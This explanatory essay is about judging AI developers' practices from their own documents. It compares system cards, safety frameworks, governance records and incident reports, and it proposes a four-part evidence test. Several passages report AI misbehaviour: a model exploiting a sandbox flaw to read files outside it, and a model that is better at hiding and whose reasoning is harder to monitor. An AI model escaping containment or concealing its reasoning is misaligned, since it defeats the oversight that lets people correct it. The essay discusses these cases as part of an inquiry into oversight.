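# Which Documents Count as Evidence of an AI Developer's Practices

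## What does it mean to judge an AI developer's transparency from its documents?

An AI developer's transparency is how much it lets outsiders know about how it builds, tests, releases and governs its models. Outsiders can rarely watch that work, so they read what the company writes about it: its policies, the reports it issues with each model, its update notes, the documents that establish who holds authority inside it, its incident reports, and its advertising. Judging a developer from these documents means deciding what each one can show about the company's practices and how far to believe it.

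Transparency in this sense differs from explainability, which concerns how a model works. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, uses transparency for "what happened", explainability for how a system reached a decision, and interpretability for why it did and what the result means to the user. NIST's idea of transparency also includes how deployment decisions were made "and by whom", which concerns the company. A developer could publish the minutes of every release meeting without knowing why its model gave a particular answer. Usage is not settled, though. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) lists model cards and system cards among the tools of explainability.

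A company can also release its model to the public while disclosing little about its practices. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers every year. The 2025 average was 40 points out of 100. The researchers call a model open if the public can obtain its weights (the numbers that training produces), and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. Open developers tended to score better, but the researchers found DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba "quite opaque" even though all three release weights.

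### Statement, commitment and conduct

A document can be evidence about what a company says, what it has bound itself to do, or what it did. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 offers an example of each.

In an interview in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Astra the company's "most aligned model ever". This statement binds nobody, and because Altman named no test, an outsider would struggle to say what would make it false. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, contains commitments. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risk that more than 100 experts helped to produce, summarises the framework as requiring OpenAI to halt further development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of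 capability, until its safeguards and security controls meet a matching standard.

Then, on launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections. Neither Altman's phrase nor the wording of the framework shows whether the new protections met the standard, or whether development stopped until they did. Answering these questions about conduct requires a record of what OpenAI tested and what it decided when the results came in.

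Companies sometimes fall short of their promises. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Stanford HAI reports that Google was significantly late in releasing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers took the matter up because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. The promise was poor evidence of what Google would do, but it gave the lawmakers a standard to hold the company to.

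Most long documents mix statements, commitments and accounts of conduct, so the distinction applies to sentences more than to whole texts. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company describes its later training as "rigorous" (a statement), promises to test its models regularly against catastrophic risk thresholds and publish the findings (a commitment), and reports that it deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model (an account of conduct). The account of conduct is still the company's own claim, but unlike "rigorous", it is specific enough that someone could show it to be false.

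### The families of documents

Policies usually come first because they cover many models at once. An acceptable use policy sets out what customers may and may not do with a product. A safety framework is a company's published rules for assessing severe risks from its models and for what it must do when a model reaches a risk threshold. Its intended readers include governments and the company's own staff, who have to apply the rules. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments to publish such frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously.

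A model card is a document that a developer issues with a model, describing the model's intended use, testing and limits. A system card is a similar but longer report that covers the model as deployed, including its safeguards, though some companies use the two names interchangeably. The developer's researchers generally write these documents around release, for customers and outside specialists.

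Release notes are dated entries describing what changed in a model or product, and a running list of them is a change log. Product teams write them when they release changes, mainly for people whose own software depends on the model. Some developers also keep a change log at the front of a system card to record corrections to the card. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the next day it deleted a quotation that it had attributed to the new model but that came from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6.

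Governance records, such as charters, trust agreements, securities filings, committee mandates and minutes, create, limit or record authority in a company. Lawyers, directors and company secretaries write them when a power changes hands or a governing body meets, and they write more for shareholders, regulators and courts than for the public. These records matter because other documents depend on them. For example, NVIDIA's safety framework requires an independent committee to approve the riskiest class of model. A reader would check the committee's mandate and minutes to learn who sits on it and what it has approved.

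Incident reports describe cases where developing or using AI caused harm or nearly did. Developers write some of them for the authorities, affected customers or the public. Anthropic included one in the Fable 5.1 card, describing how an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. *RiskLens* (2026) describes two collections of reports compiled by outsiders, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, neither of which relies on developers to report incidents.

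Marketing material is written to win customers, investors or goodwill, and communications staff time it to a launch. Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5 included feedback from customers with early access and a short paragraph reporting a low level of misaligned behaviour. It referred readers to the system card for the full assessment. Some documents are harder to classify. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra came out on the same day as the launch and the system card, and it reads partly like a summary of the card and partly like an announcement.

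### How model cards grew into system cards

Model cards were originally much shorter. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers accompany every released model with a record of one to two pages. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, and such faults had been discovered only after the systems were in use. The proposed card had nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Most importantly, developers would break down test results by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for some people.

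"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards. The first describes a detector of smiles in photographs, and shows that its "smiling" labels were wrong more often for older men than for other groups. The second compares two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. The paper concludes from this that a developer should update the card with each new release.

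A model is seldom used alone. Meta pointed out in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) that it might use an image classifier to flag harmful content in one product and to recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier would leave out most of what mattered to the people affected. Its first system card covered how Instagram ranks posts in the feed. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea. Meta acknowledged from the start that system cards go out of date as the system changes, and that too much detail could help attackers.

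The two kinds of card have since become very different. About 67% of models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, have a model card, and half of those cards contain roughly 238 words or fewer, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a reviewer put the length of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models at 319 pages and admitted to skipping parts. The subject has also shifted. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages and covers catastrophic risk, cyberattack skills, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment, the model's welfare, and capabilities. Bias, the original reason for model cards, shares about seven pages with election integrity.

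### Who reads them, and what they need

Bengio and colleagues class documentation under risk governance, the part of risk management that ties tests and decisions to an organisation's aims and to the people responsible. They treat measures that lower a risk, such as access controls, separately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says outright that documentation does not reduce risk directly. Any benefit comes from somebody reading the document and acting on it, so it matters who reads it.

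Regulators read a developer's documents to check whether it is meeting its duties, including those under disclosure laws where these exist, and large customers read them before buying. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, instructed US federal agencies to request an acceptable use policy from any vendor of a language model, along with model, system or data cards, user guides and a channel for complaints. Vought, who directs the White House budget office, wanted only to establish whether the models are truthful and politically neutral. An agency that needs more can ask for the vendor's bias tests and the methods behind them. Vought also noted that few vendors produce all three types of card.

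Researchers want detail that they can compare across companies. Journalists look for whatever the launch post played down. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), for example, includes OpenAI's admission that Astra is better at hiding. There is little evidence on investors, and the closest example is a market analyst's note, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), which presents the company's benchmark results alongside a decline, documented in the system card, in how easy it is to monitor the model's reasoning for misalignment.

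Smith and colleagues measured some of these differences. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI or products on top of it, and 56 policymakers and policy advisers. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, including source citations, independent audits and public documentation, and said whether the AI tool they used offered each one. The researchers put the importance ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of respondents who said the feature was available. The average gap was 35 points for users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. 28% of users said current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

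About 29% of users had heard of or used system cards, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. The figures for model cards were similar (32%, 76% and 70%). Users who knew system cards also found them less useful than builders did. Most of the public therefore probably learns about these documents second-hand, through a journalist or an employer's purchasing department, if at all. Smith and colleagues warn against taking this as a reason to publish less.

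The features people found most useful depended on their task as well as their job. When users imagined asking a chatbot about their health, the share who put usage limits among their top three features rose from 12% to 44%. Among builders who had to choose between models, a task close to judging a developer, 77% picked at least one feature such as audits or training data, up from 56% in a low-stakes scenario.

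The gap scores measure what people believed was available, which may differ from what a company had published. Of the 400 respondents, 97 could not say whether documentation existed for their tool. The researchers recruited many of the policymakers through personal networks, and they did not study journalists or investors as groups.

### Who writes the evidence

All of these readers depend on the company they are judging, because it writes most of the evidence. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent them from misleading readers, deliberately or not, and wanted outside audits as well.

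Anthropic states in the Fable 5.1 card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. Outside testers also contributed, but the public often reads such testers' findings in the developer's words. In April 2026, one of Anthropic's corrections to the Mythos Preview card was to its account of work by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, which had not matched the latest version of the group's own report. There is no standard external audit of whether companies follow their safety frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues find that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks.

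The documents still have some value as evidence. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and OpenAI reported the decline in monitorability in its own system card. A company has little reason to invent admissions like these, so they deserve more weight than its praise of itself. But the company still decides which findings to include, how to word them, and whether outsiders learn who made a decision, what it covered, how they reached it and what came of it.

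## When is a document primary evidence, and what must it state?

Historians divide sources into primary ones, which come from the events under study, and secondary ones, which are later accounts of them. Whether a document about an AI developer is primary depends on what someone wants to prove with it, rather than on whether the developer or a journalist wrote it. Even a primary source can be wrong, or too vague to prove anything.

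### "Primary" depends on the question

Ithaca College Library's *Research 101*, a guide for students, gives the example of a modern book about the Boston Tea Party, which is a secondary source for the event but a primary source for its author's life. Joseph Martin, a historian of science, argues in an article for the American Historical Association (2021) that "primary" describes how a source relates to an argument. Martin says students struggle because they treat it as a property of the source itself, when they can't meaningfully classify a source until they know the question.

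When a company says in a press release that its new model is the safest it has ever built, the press release is the best possible evidence that the company made this claim, when, and in what words, because the company made the claim by publishing it. The press release is weak evidence that the model is the safest, because the company wanted to sell the model and would probably have written something similar even if it weren't.

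American courts make the same distinction. Under the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a statement made outside the trial is hearsay only if a party offers it "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". An investor who sued over a misleading announcement could use it to show what the company had told the market, but the company could not normally use it to prove that its model was safe. The rules also allow a party to use its opponent's own statements against it. When a speaker is unavailable to testify, a separate exception covers statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. The same reasoning supports giving extra weight to OpenAI's admission that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

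A document can be a primary source for some claims and a secondary source for others. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 is a primary source for the tests that Anthropic's own staff ran. Where Anthropic summarises an outside tester's work in a card, the card is a secondary source for that work, and a careful reader would look for the tester's own report. Disciplines also classify sources differently. According to Ithaca College Library, historians would call almost any scholarly publication secondary to the event it describes, whereas scientists call a paper primary if it reports its authors' own results. A reader comparing benchmark scores in a system card uses the scientists' convention, while one asking who approved the release uses the historians' and has to remember that the company wrote the card for publication.

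A primary artifact is a document that an organization produced as part of the conduct in question, or as the formal record of it, and that someone uses as direct evidence of that conduct. For example, the minutes of a release meeting are a primary artifact if the question is who approved the release. A launch post is a primary artifact of the company's marketing but not of its testing.

The social researchers Sidney and Beatrice Webb used a similar distinction. According to the sociologist John Scott (1990), they reserved the word "document" for texts written to get something done, such as accounts, returns and statutes. They called newspapers, sermons, biographies and similar texts "contemporary literature", and trusted these less because nobody could be sure that they recorded events accurately. Scott agrees about the literature but thinks the Webbs trusted documents too much, since documents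 can be just as inaccurate or biased. Being a primary artifact is therefore not enough to make a text credible.

### Scott's four criteria

Scott proposes four criteria for judging any evidence in social research, whether it is a diary, an interview or an official return:

- Authenticity: is the evidence genuine, and is its origin beyond question?
- Credibility: is it free from error and distortion?
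- Representativeness: is it typical of its kind and, if not, does the researcher know how untypical it is?
- Meaning: is it clear and comprehensible?

For a document on a developer's own website, differing versions are a more realistic problem than forgery. Scott notes that a researcher who reuses old questionnaires will want to know where they have been since the original study and whether anyone has edited or copied them. Anthropic corrected its Mythos Preview card the day after publishing it, so two people who downloaded the card a day apart may have different texts. Anyone who relies on a card should note its date and version.

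A credible document must be both sincere and accurate. A company may honestly publish a wrong number because its test software had a bug, or it may publish a correct number that it picked because the others looked worse. Scott adds that observers have to consider whether people staged an event for them. The equivalent here would be a demonstration a developer prepared for journalists.

Under Scott's criterion of representativeness, evidence can be atypical as long as the researcher knows how typical it is and limits the conclusions accordingly. He asks, for example, whether an archive has destroyed some of its questionnaires, and whether it did so to save space or to hide a flaw in the study. He also sorts documents by access. Only insiders can see closed documents, outsiders need permission to see restricted ones, and nearly anyone can see archival ones. Outsiders who study an AI developer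 mostly work with what it has chosen to publish. If a company issues detailed cards for its flagship models but nothing for the models that only its staff use, the cards may be excellent evidence, but only about the flagships.

The criterion of meaning is easy to underrate because most of these documents are in plain English. Scott warns researchers against borrowing an organisation's administrative categories, such as the official classes of criminal offence, without asking whether they match the concept being studied. "Critical" in OpenAI's framework and "low" in Anthropic's risk estimate are such categories, which each company defined for its own purposes. A reader who equates Anthropic's "low" with the everyday sense of the word, or with another company's "low", may be equating things that have little in common.

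### How auditors treat a company's own records

Scott's criteria apply to every kind of evidence, so they offer little specific help when most of the evidence comes from the party under examination. Financial auditors routinely face this problem because they check accounts a company has prepared, largely against the company's own records.

The main international standard on audit evidence is ISA 500, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issues and national bodies adopt, sometimes with small changes. New Zealand's current version is the External Reporting Board's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026). In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow *AS 1105*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Both standards distinguish the quantity of evidence (its sufficiency) from its quality (its appropriateness),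 and divide quality into relevance and reliability. The PCAOB states that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If a developer calls its testing rigorous in a launch post, a policy and a system card, those statements do not count as three pieces of evidence.

Whether a document is relevant can depend on whether the suspected error is an overstatement or an understatement. The XRB gives the example of money a company owes its suppliers. An auditor who suspects that the company has overstated these debts can check the ones in its books, but an auditor who suspects an understatement has to look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements, because the missing debts won't be in the books. Similarly, someone could verify every entry in a developer's list of safety incidents and still not know whether the list was complete. To find omissions, they would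 have to start from another source, such as users' complaints or an outside database, and check whether those cases appear in the list.

Evidence for one claim also can't replace evidence for another. Inspecting a warehouse may show that the stock exists, but not what it is worth. Similarly, a document that establishes a safety committee shows that the committee exists, but not whether it has ever refused anything.

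According to the XRB, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from an independent source, if the company has effective controls over how staff prepare and maintain it, or if the auditor obtained it directly. Written evidence is also generally more reliable than oral evidence. The XRB's example is a record of a meeting written at the time, which is more reliable than a later oral account of what people discussed. By this rule, the minutes of a release decision would be more reliable than an executive's recollections in an interview. The XRB stresses that there are important exceptions. For example, an independent source may not know much about the subject.

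Auditors may use information that the company itself produced, but they must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so, and judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who has only questioned company personnel does not have enough evidence to conclude that a control is effective. Someone who has only read a developer's description of its safety process is in much the same position.

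Outside researchers with access to a model can also repeat a published test, just as auditors sometimes repeat a company's procedure to see if they get the same result. For statements about what managers intend to do, the XRB suggests checking whether they have carried out their stated intentions before. Google's delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 model card is evidence of this type and bears on how much to rely on its next promise to publish.

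The international standard is under revision. AUASB, the Australian standards board, summarised the proposals in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (August 2026). Auditors would have to evaluate relevance and reliability, which they now need only consider. The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias, and credibility. Two of these are also on Scott's list. The IAASB expects auditors to decide which attributes matter for their purpose rather than treat them as a checklist. It also proposes that information become audit evidence only after an auditor has applied some procedure to it. Final standards are due in the last quarter of 2027, according to IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

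The comparison with auditing is limited because an auditor can ask for the underlying records, while most readers of a system card have no standing to ask for anything. The XRB also treats management's refusal to confirm something in writing as evidence in its own right, but a developer that ignores a researcher's question may be hiding something or may just be busy.

### Why courts trust routine records

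Courts also consider why a record was made when deciding how far to trust it. Business records are hearsay when a company uses them to prove what happened, but the Federal Rules of Evidence admit them under certain conditions. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The business must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness must show all this, in person or by certificate. The judge can still exclude the record if the other side shows that the source or the circumstances make it untrustworthy.

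The exception exists partly because large organisations divide up their work. Judge Learned Hand observed, in a passage that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), that each person in a modern business contributes only a small part of a transaction, so nobody can testify to the whole and only the records can show it. This is probably true of a large AI developer too, where one team may test a model, another build its safeguards and a third decide on the release.

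The drafting committee's notes to *Rule 803* of the Federal Rules of Evidence list the usual reasons why business records are considered reliable. Businesses check them systematically, and staff who make entries every day develop habits of precision. Their job often requires them to be accurate. The business also relies on the records itself, so it suffers if they are wrong.

*Palmer v. Hoffman* shows a limit to this trust. A train was in a collision at a level crossing in Massachusetts on the night of December 25, 1940. A man whose wife died sued the railroad, and the jury had to consider whether the crew had failed to ring a bell, blow a whistle or keep a light burning. Two days after the accident, the train's engineer gave a signed statement to a railroad official and a representative of the state's public utilities commission. He died before the trial, and the railroad wanted to use his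 statement as a business record, arguing that it took such statements in the regular course of business.

The Supreme Court agreed with the lower courts that the statement should stay out. Payrolls, accounts and bills of lading help a railroad run trains, unlike accident statements, whose "primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading." The Court worried that if making a record regularly were enough, any business could set up a system for recording its own version of its accidents and have those versions treated as trustworthy.

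Lawyers have since argued about how broadly this applies. The court of appeals had described the engineer's statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent", but a dissenting judge replied that hardly any grocer's account book would pass such a test. The drafting committee sided partly with the dissenter. Its notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence pointed out that courts had not traditionally excluded records for being self-serving, and it chose to admit regular records unless the circumstances suggested that they were untrustworthy. It also noted decisions that depended on which party offered the document. One court rejected a doctor's report offered by the party that had commissioned it, while another accepted such a report when the opposing party offered it.

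A reader can usefully ask whether an AI developer itself depends on a document. If engineers use a test log to decide whether a model is ready, errors in the log will cause them trouble, as errors in a payroll would. A statement written for critics after a scandal is closer to the engineer's account of the collision. System cards fall in between. Staff may compile a card from working records, but they write it for outsiders, and issuing one with every model doesn't make it a working record.

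The rules also address information that passes through several people. A police officer who writes down a bystander's story has a duty to be accurate, but the bystander does not, so an accurate report may contain a false story. Similarly, a developer can mislead readers of a system card by faithfully reproducing a contractor's inaccurate figures.

The U.S. Courts' text also allows the absence of an entry as evidence that something did not happen, provided that the business regularly kept a record of such things. If a developer logs every outage and the log has no entry for a certain day, there was probably no outage that day. A press release that mentions no outage would not be evidence of that, because developers don't use press releases to keep track of outages.

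### The four-part test

Scott, the auditors and the courts mainly ask whether to believe a document. Documents from AI developers often raise a more basic problem, which is that they may not say anything specific enough to believe or disbelieve. A policy can be genuine, sincere and up to date and still not explain why a developer put a particular model on sale.

A document is direct evidence of how a company makes a decision only if it states who decides, what the decision covers, how the company reaches it and what the outcomes were. This four-part test is an analytical tool, not an established standard like ISA 500. It draws on the traditions above, especially the auditors' requirement that a company's information be precise and detailed enough for its purpose. Audit cards, a proposed format for reporting the circumstances of an evaluation, cover some of the same ground.

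The decision locus is the named person, team, committee or board with authority to make the decision. "The safety committee must approve each release, and the chief executive cannot overrule it" identifies one, but "we" and "leadership" are too vague. The most misleading wording describes people who took part but had no power over the decision. If a company writes that its safety researchers and outside experts reviewed a model, readers still don't know whether any of them could have stopped the release. Without a decision locus, readers tend to credit or blame the wrong people. For example, they may assume that the researchers who wrote a frank system card also approved the model, when an executive approved it against their advice.

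A document's scope is the models, versions, products, uses, places and dates it applies to. A good statement of scope identifies the exact version and whether the company tested it with the safeguards customers would get. A product name is not enough, because a company may change the model behind it several times a year. The term "frontier models" is also too vague unless the company defines it. When the scope is missing, people stretch the evidence too far by applying results for one version to its successor, or by assuming that a rule for public releases also protects against misuse by the company's own staff. Auditors take similar care with dates. Proof that a customer eventually paid a bill suggests that the debt was real, but not necessarily that the company recorded it in the right year.

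The third point, process, means the steps, tests, thresholds and reviews by which the company reaches its decision. The XRB expects an auditor who is checking a control to work out beforehand what would show that the control had worked and what would count as a departure from it. A developer's account of its process should likewise go beyond listing tests and make clear what result would count as a failure and what would follow. Adjectives such as "rigorous" and "extensive" don't provide this information, and neither do figures such as the number of outside testers or the hours they spent. A company could spend 10,000 hours testing a model without there being any result that would have delayed the launch, and a reader who didn't notice the missing threshold would mistake the testing for a safeguard.

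Outcomes are the results, decisions, exceptions and failures that came from applying the process. To report them adequately, a document must give the result, the threshold and the decision that followed. "The model passed our evaluations" is not enough, because the reader can't tell by how much it passed or whether it did so at the first attempt. Scores without a decision are also incomplete. The release itself proves that someone decided to go ahead, but they may have skipped the process. If a document omits outcomes, readers are likely to make the mistake of assuming that the company followed its own rules. Auditors avoid this mistake by checking whether a control works in practice, even when its design looks sensible.

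### A worked example

Consider a constructed sentence of a type that is easy to imagine on a company's website: "We test our models rigorously before release."

It has no decision locus, because "we" could be anyone in the company. The scope is vague, since "our models" may or may not include minor updates or models that only employees use, and "before release" gives the order of events but no dates. The word "test" shows that there is a process, but the company names no test or threshold, and "rigorously" is its own opinion. The company also gives no outcomes, so the sentence would still be true if every model had failed and the company had released them all anyway.

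The following paragraph is also constructed, and the company, model and figures are invented:

> On 3 March, the Release Committee, which has sole authority to approve releases, considered releasing version 2.1 of our model in the chat app and the developer platform. Our framework permits release only if the model completes fewer than 5 of the 40 tasks in our cyberattack test and fully answers no more than 1% of 2,000 dangerous biology questions. Version 2.1 completed 3 tasks but answered 32 questions (1.6%), and the committee refused approval. Engineers then added a filter to both products. In a second test on 17 March, the model answered 8 questions (0.4%), and the committee approved the release four to one. We did not repeat the cyberattack test.

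This paragraph covers all four points. The decision locus is the committee, and the scope is one version in two products at a known date. The process includes two tests, each with a threshold. The outcomes include a failure, a remedy, a divided vote and a step that the company left out. Unlike the original sentence, the paragraph lets readers conclude that a failed test delayed this model by two weeks, that nobody measured the filter's effect on cyberattacks, and that the results don't apply to a copy of the model without the filter.

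But the company might have made the whole thing up. Even if every word is true, the biology questions might be too easy to reveal a dangerous model, or 1% might be a reckless threshold. The detail does give people specific claims to check, while "We test our models rigorously" would give them no obvious place to start. An investigator could ask for the minutes of 3 March or talk to the member who voted against, and a researcher with the right access could repeat the tests.

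### Reading documents together

Most documents do not satisfy all four points, often for good reasons. Suppose the same invented company has a safety framework that reads: "The Release Committee must approve every public release of a general-purpose model. It may do so only if the model stays below the thresholds in our cyberattack and biology tests." If the framework also lists the tests and thresholds, it supplies a decision locus, a scope and a process. It has no outcomes because the company wrote it before the committee met. This omission is not a flaw, but it means the framework is not evidence that the committee ever enforced a threshold.

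The table shows what each family of documents can usually be expected to provide, given its purpose. Individual documents may do better or worse.

| Document | Decision locus | Scope | Process | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy or safety framework | Often | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model or system card | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Test results; decisions less often |
| Release notes | Rarely | Version and date | Rarely | The change itself |
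| Governance record | Yes | The powers or matter concerned | Voting and approval rules | In minutes, not in charters |
| Incident report | Sometimes | One event | How the company responded | Yes, for that event |
| Marketing material | Rarely | Product name | Rarely | Selected successes |

No row is complete, so anyone who wants a full account of a decision has to combine several documents. For the invented company, they might take the threshold from the framework, the test result from the system card and the vote from the minutes.

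The documents must all concern the same decision, because otherwise a reader could take each of the four answers from a document about a different one. The framework must be the edition in force on the day of the decision, since a company can change a threshold between the test and the launch. The card must cover the version that the committee considered. If the framework refers to a "Release Committee" and the minutes come from a "Safety Board", the reader needs some evidence that these are the same body.

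Combining documents also makes an account fuller, but not necessarily more credible. The XRB notes that auditors ordinarily gain more assurance from consistent evidence from different sources than from the same items considered individually, as when an independent source supports a company's internal records. If the card, the minutes and the launch post all take their figures from one test log, they will agree even when the log is wrong. Corroboration requires a source that doesn't depend on the one that made the claim.

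Under the courts' approach to missing entries, a gap that remains means more if the company regularly records that kind of information. If six system cards in a row included the committee's vote and the seventh doesn't, a reader has reason to wonder why. But if no card has ever included a vote, a reader can learn very little about the latest model from its absence.

### Does the test reward paperwork?

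One possible objection is that this test favours companies that are good at paperwork over companies that behave well. Suppose a small developer's researchers find a worrying result, hold the model back for two months to fix it, and publish nothing about it. A larger developer publishes full minutes, which show that its model failed two of three thresholds and that the committee approved it anyway because a competitor had just launched. The larger developer satisfies all four points and the small one satisfies none.

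The test measures what a document can prove, so its results don't show which of the two companies is safer. The larger developer's minutes are strong evidence that it ignored its own rules. The small developer behaved better, but outsiders have no way to know that. If a document omits one of the four points, a reader can't tell what happened, which is a reason to withhold credit but not to assume misconduct.

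The objection is stronger when people treat thorough documentation as a sign of safety, as a busy customer or a careless reader of a transparency index might. Companies then have a reason to produce documents that satisfy the test, whether or not anyone inside uses them. The U.S. Supreme Court saw this danger in making regularity the test for business records. For example, a developer could hire people to write minutes for a committee that meets only after the decision, and those minutes might include a named body, a version number, thresholds and results.

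The best way to guard against a document written for show is to look for signs that the company relied on it when making its decision. A committee paper from the week before a launch is better evidence than a polished summary from the month after, even if the summary is more complete. It also helps if the document records something inconvenient, such as a delay or a refusal, since a committee that exists only for show has little reason to refuse anything. A company could invent a refusal, but that would be risky because the staff who worked on the model would know it never happened.

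## What can a policy or safety framework prove?

A company creates a rule by adopting it, so the published text is the best evidence of what the rule is, when it took effect and what it covers. The text is much weaker evidence of what the company's staff do, because a company can publish a policy and not follow it. Adopting a rule does make the conduct it calls for somewhat more likely, since employees have instructions to follow and critics have something to cite.

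### Usage and data policies

To judge whether a company enforces its acceptable use policy, outsiders need the policy, a description of how the company finds and deals with violations, and figures on how often it has done so. Companies can publish the description without the figures.

For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a model that writes and runs code, describes how the company monitors for malicious cyber activity, which it forbids. An automated monitor flags suspicious sessions for further analysis, with human review of some high-risk cases. OpenAI may then warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. The card gives test results for the monitor but no count of warnings or bans. On a deliberately difficult set of user prompts, the monitor caught 77.8% of those that were harmful or high-risk, but only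 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were harmful or high-risk. Readers can't work out from these percentages how many customers broke the rules or what happened to them.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, lists OpenAI's regular reports on disrupted malicious uses as one of the company's strengths. These reports are evidence that OpenAI acted in the cases they describe. To estimate how consistently it acts, we would also need to know how many accounts it flagged and what share of those it penalised. Even with those figures, a rise in bans could mean either more abuse or better detection.

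Outsiders can partly check some data policies. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI states that website owners can opt out of training by blocking its crawler, GPTBot. An owner who does this can check the site's logs to see whether GPTBot still visits, but cannot tell from them whether OpenAI got the same pages from someone else's archive.

Retention policies are hard for outsiders to check because deletion happens inside the company. If a company promises to delete chats after 30 days, the promise is direct evidence of what it told its customers, but confirming that the chats were deleted would take deletion records or an auditor's test. The policy may also exempt backups or chats flagged for abuse, and a court can order the company to keep data it would otherwise delete.

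### A safety framework step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how a safety framework is meant to work. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, appears to still be in force. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

OpenAI begins by choosing which risks to track. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, beyond what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI puts five other capabilities in "Research Categories",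 which it studies but does not consider ready for full tracking. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model at the High level would significantly increase existing risks, while a model at the Critical level would create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers, a weakness that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found across the industry.

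Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests. It has decided in advance what scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG considers all the available evidence and can ask for deeper investigation, so a high score alone does not establish that the model has reached the threshold.

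Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI must halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets development resume once OpenAI has worked out what the safeguards should be, although other passages require safeguards to be in place during development. The International AI Safety Report summarizes the rule more strictly, saying that the safeguards themselves must meet the standard before work resumes.

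The SAG assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the SAG. The framework is good evidence that this power exists, but it can't show whether leadership has used it or whether the people who are supposed to do the work are still in place. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report, and the framework can't resolve the dispute because its text would be the same either way.

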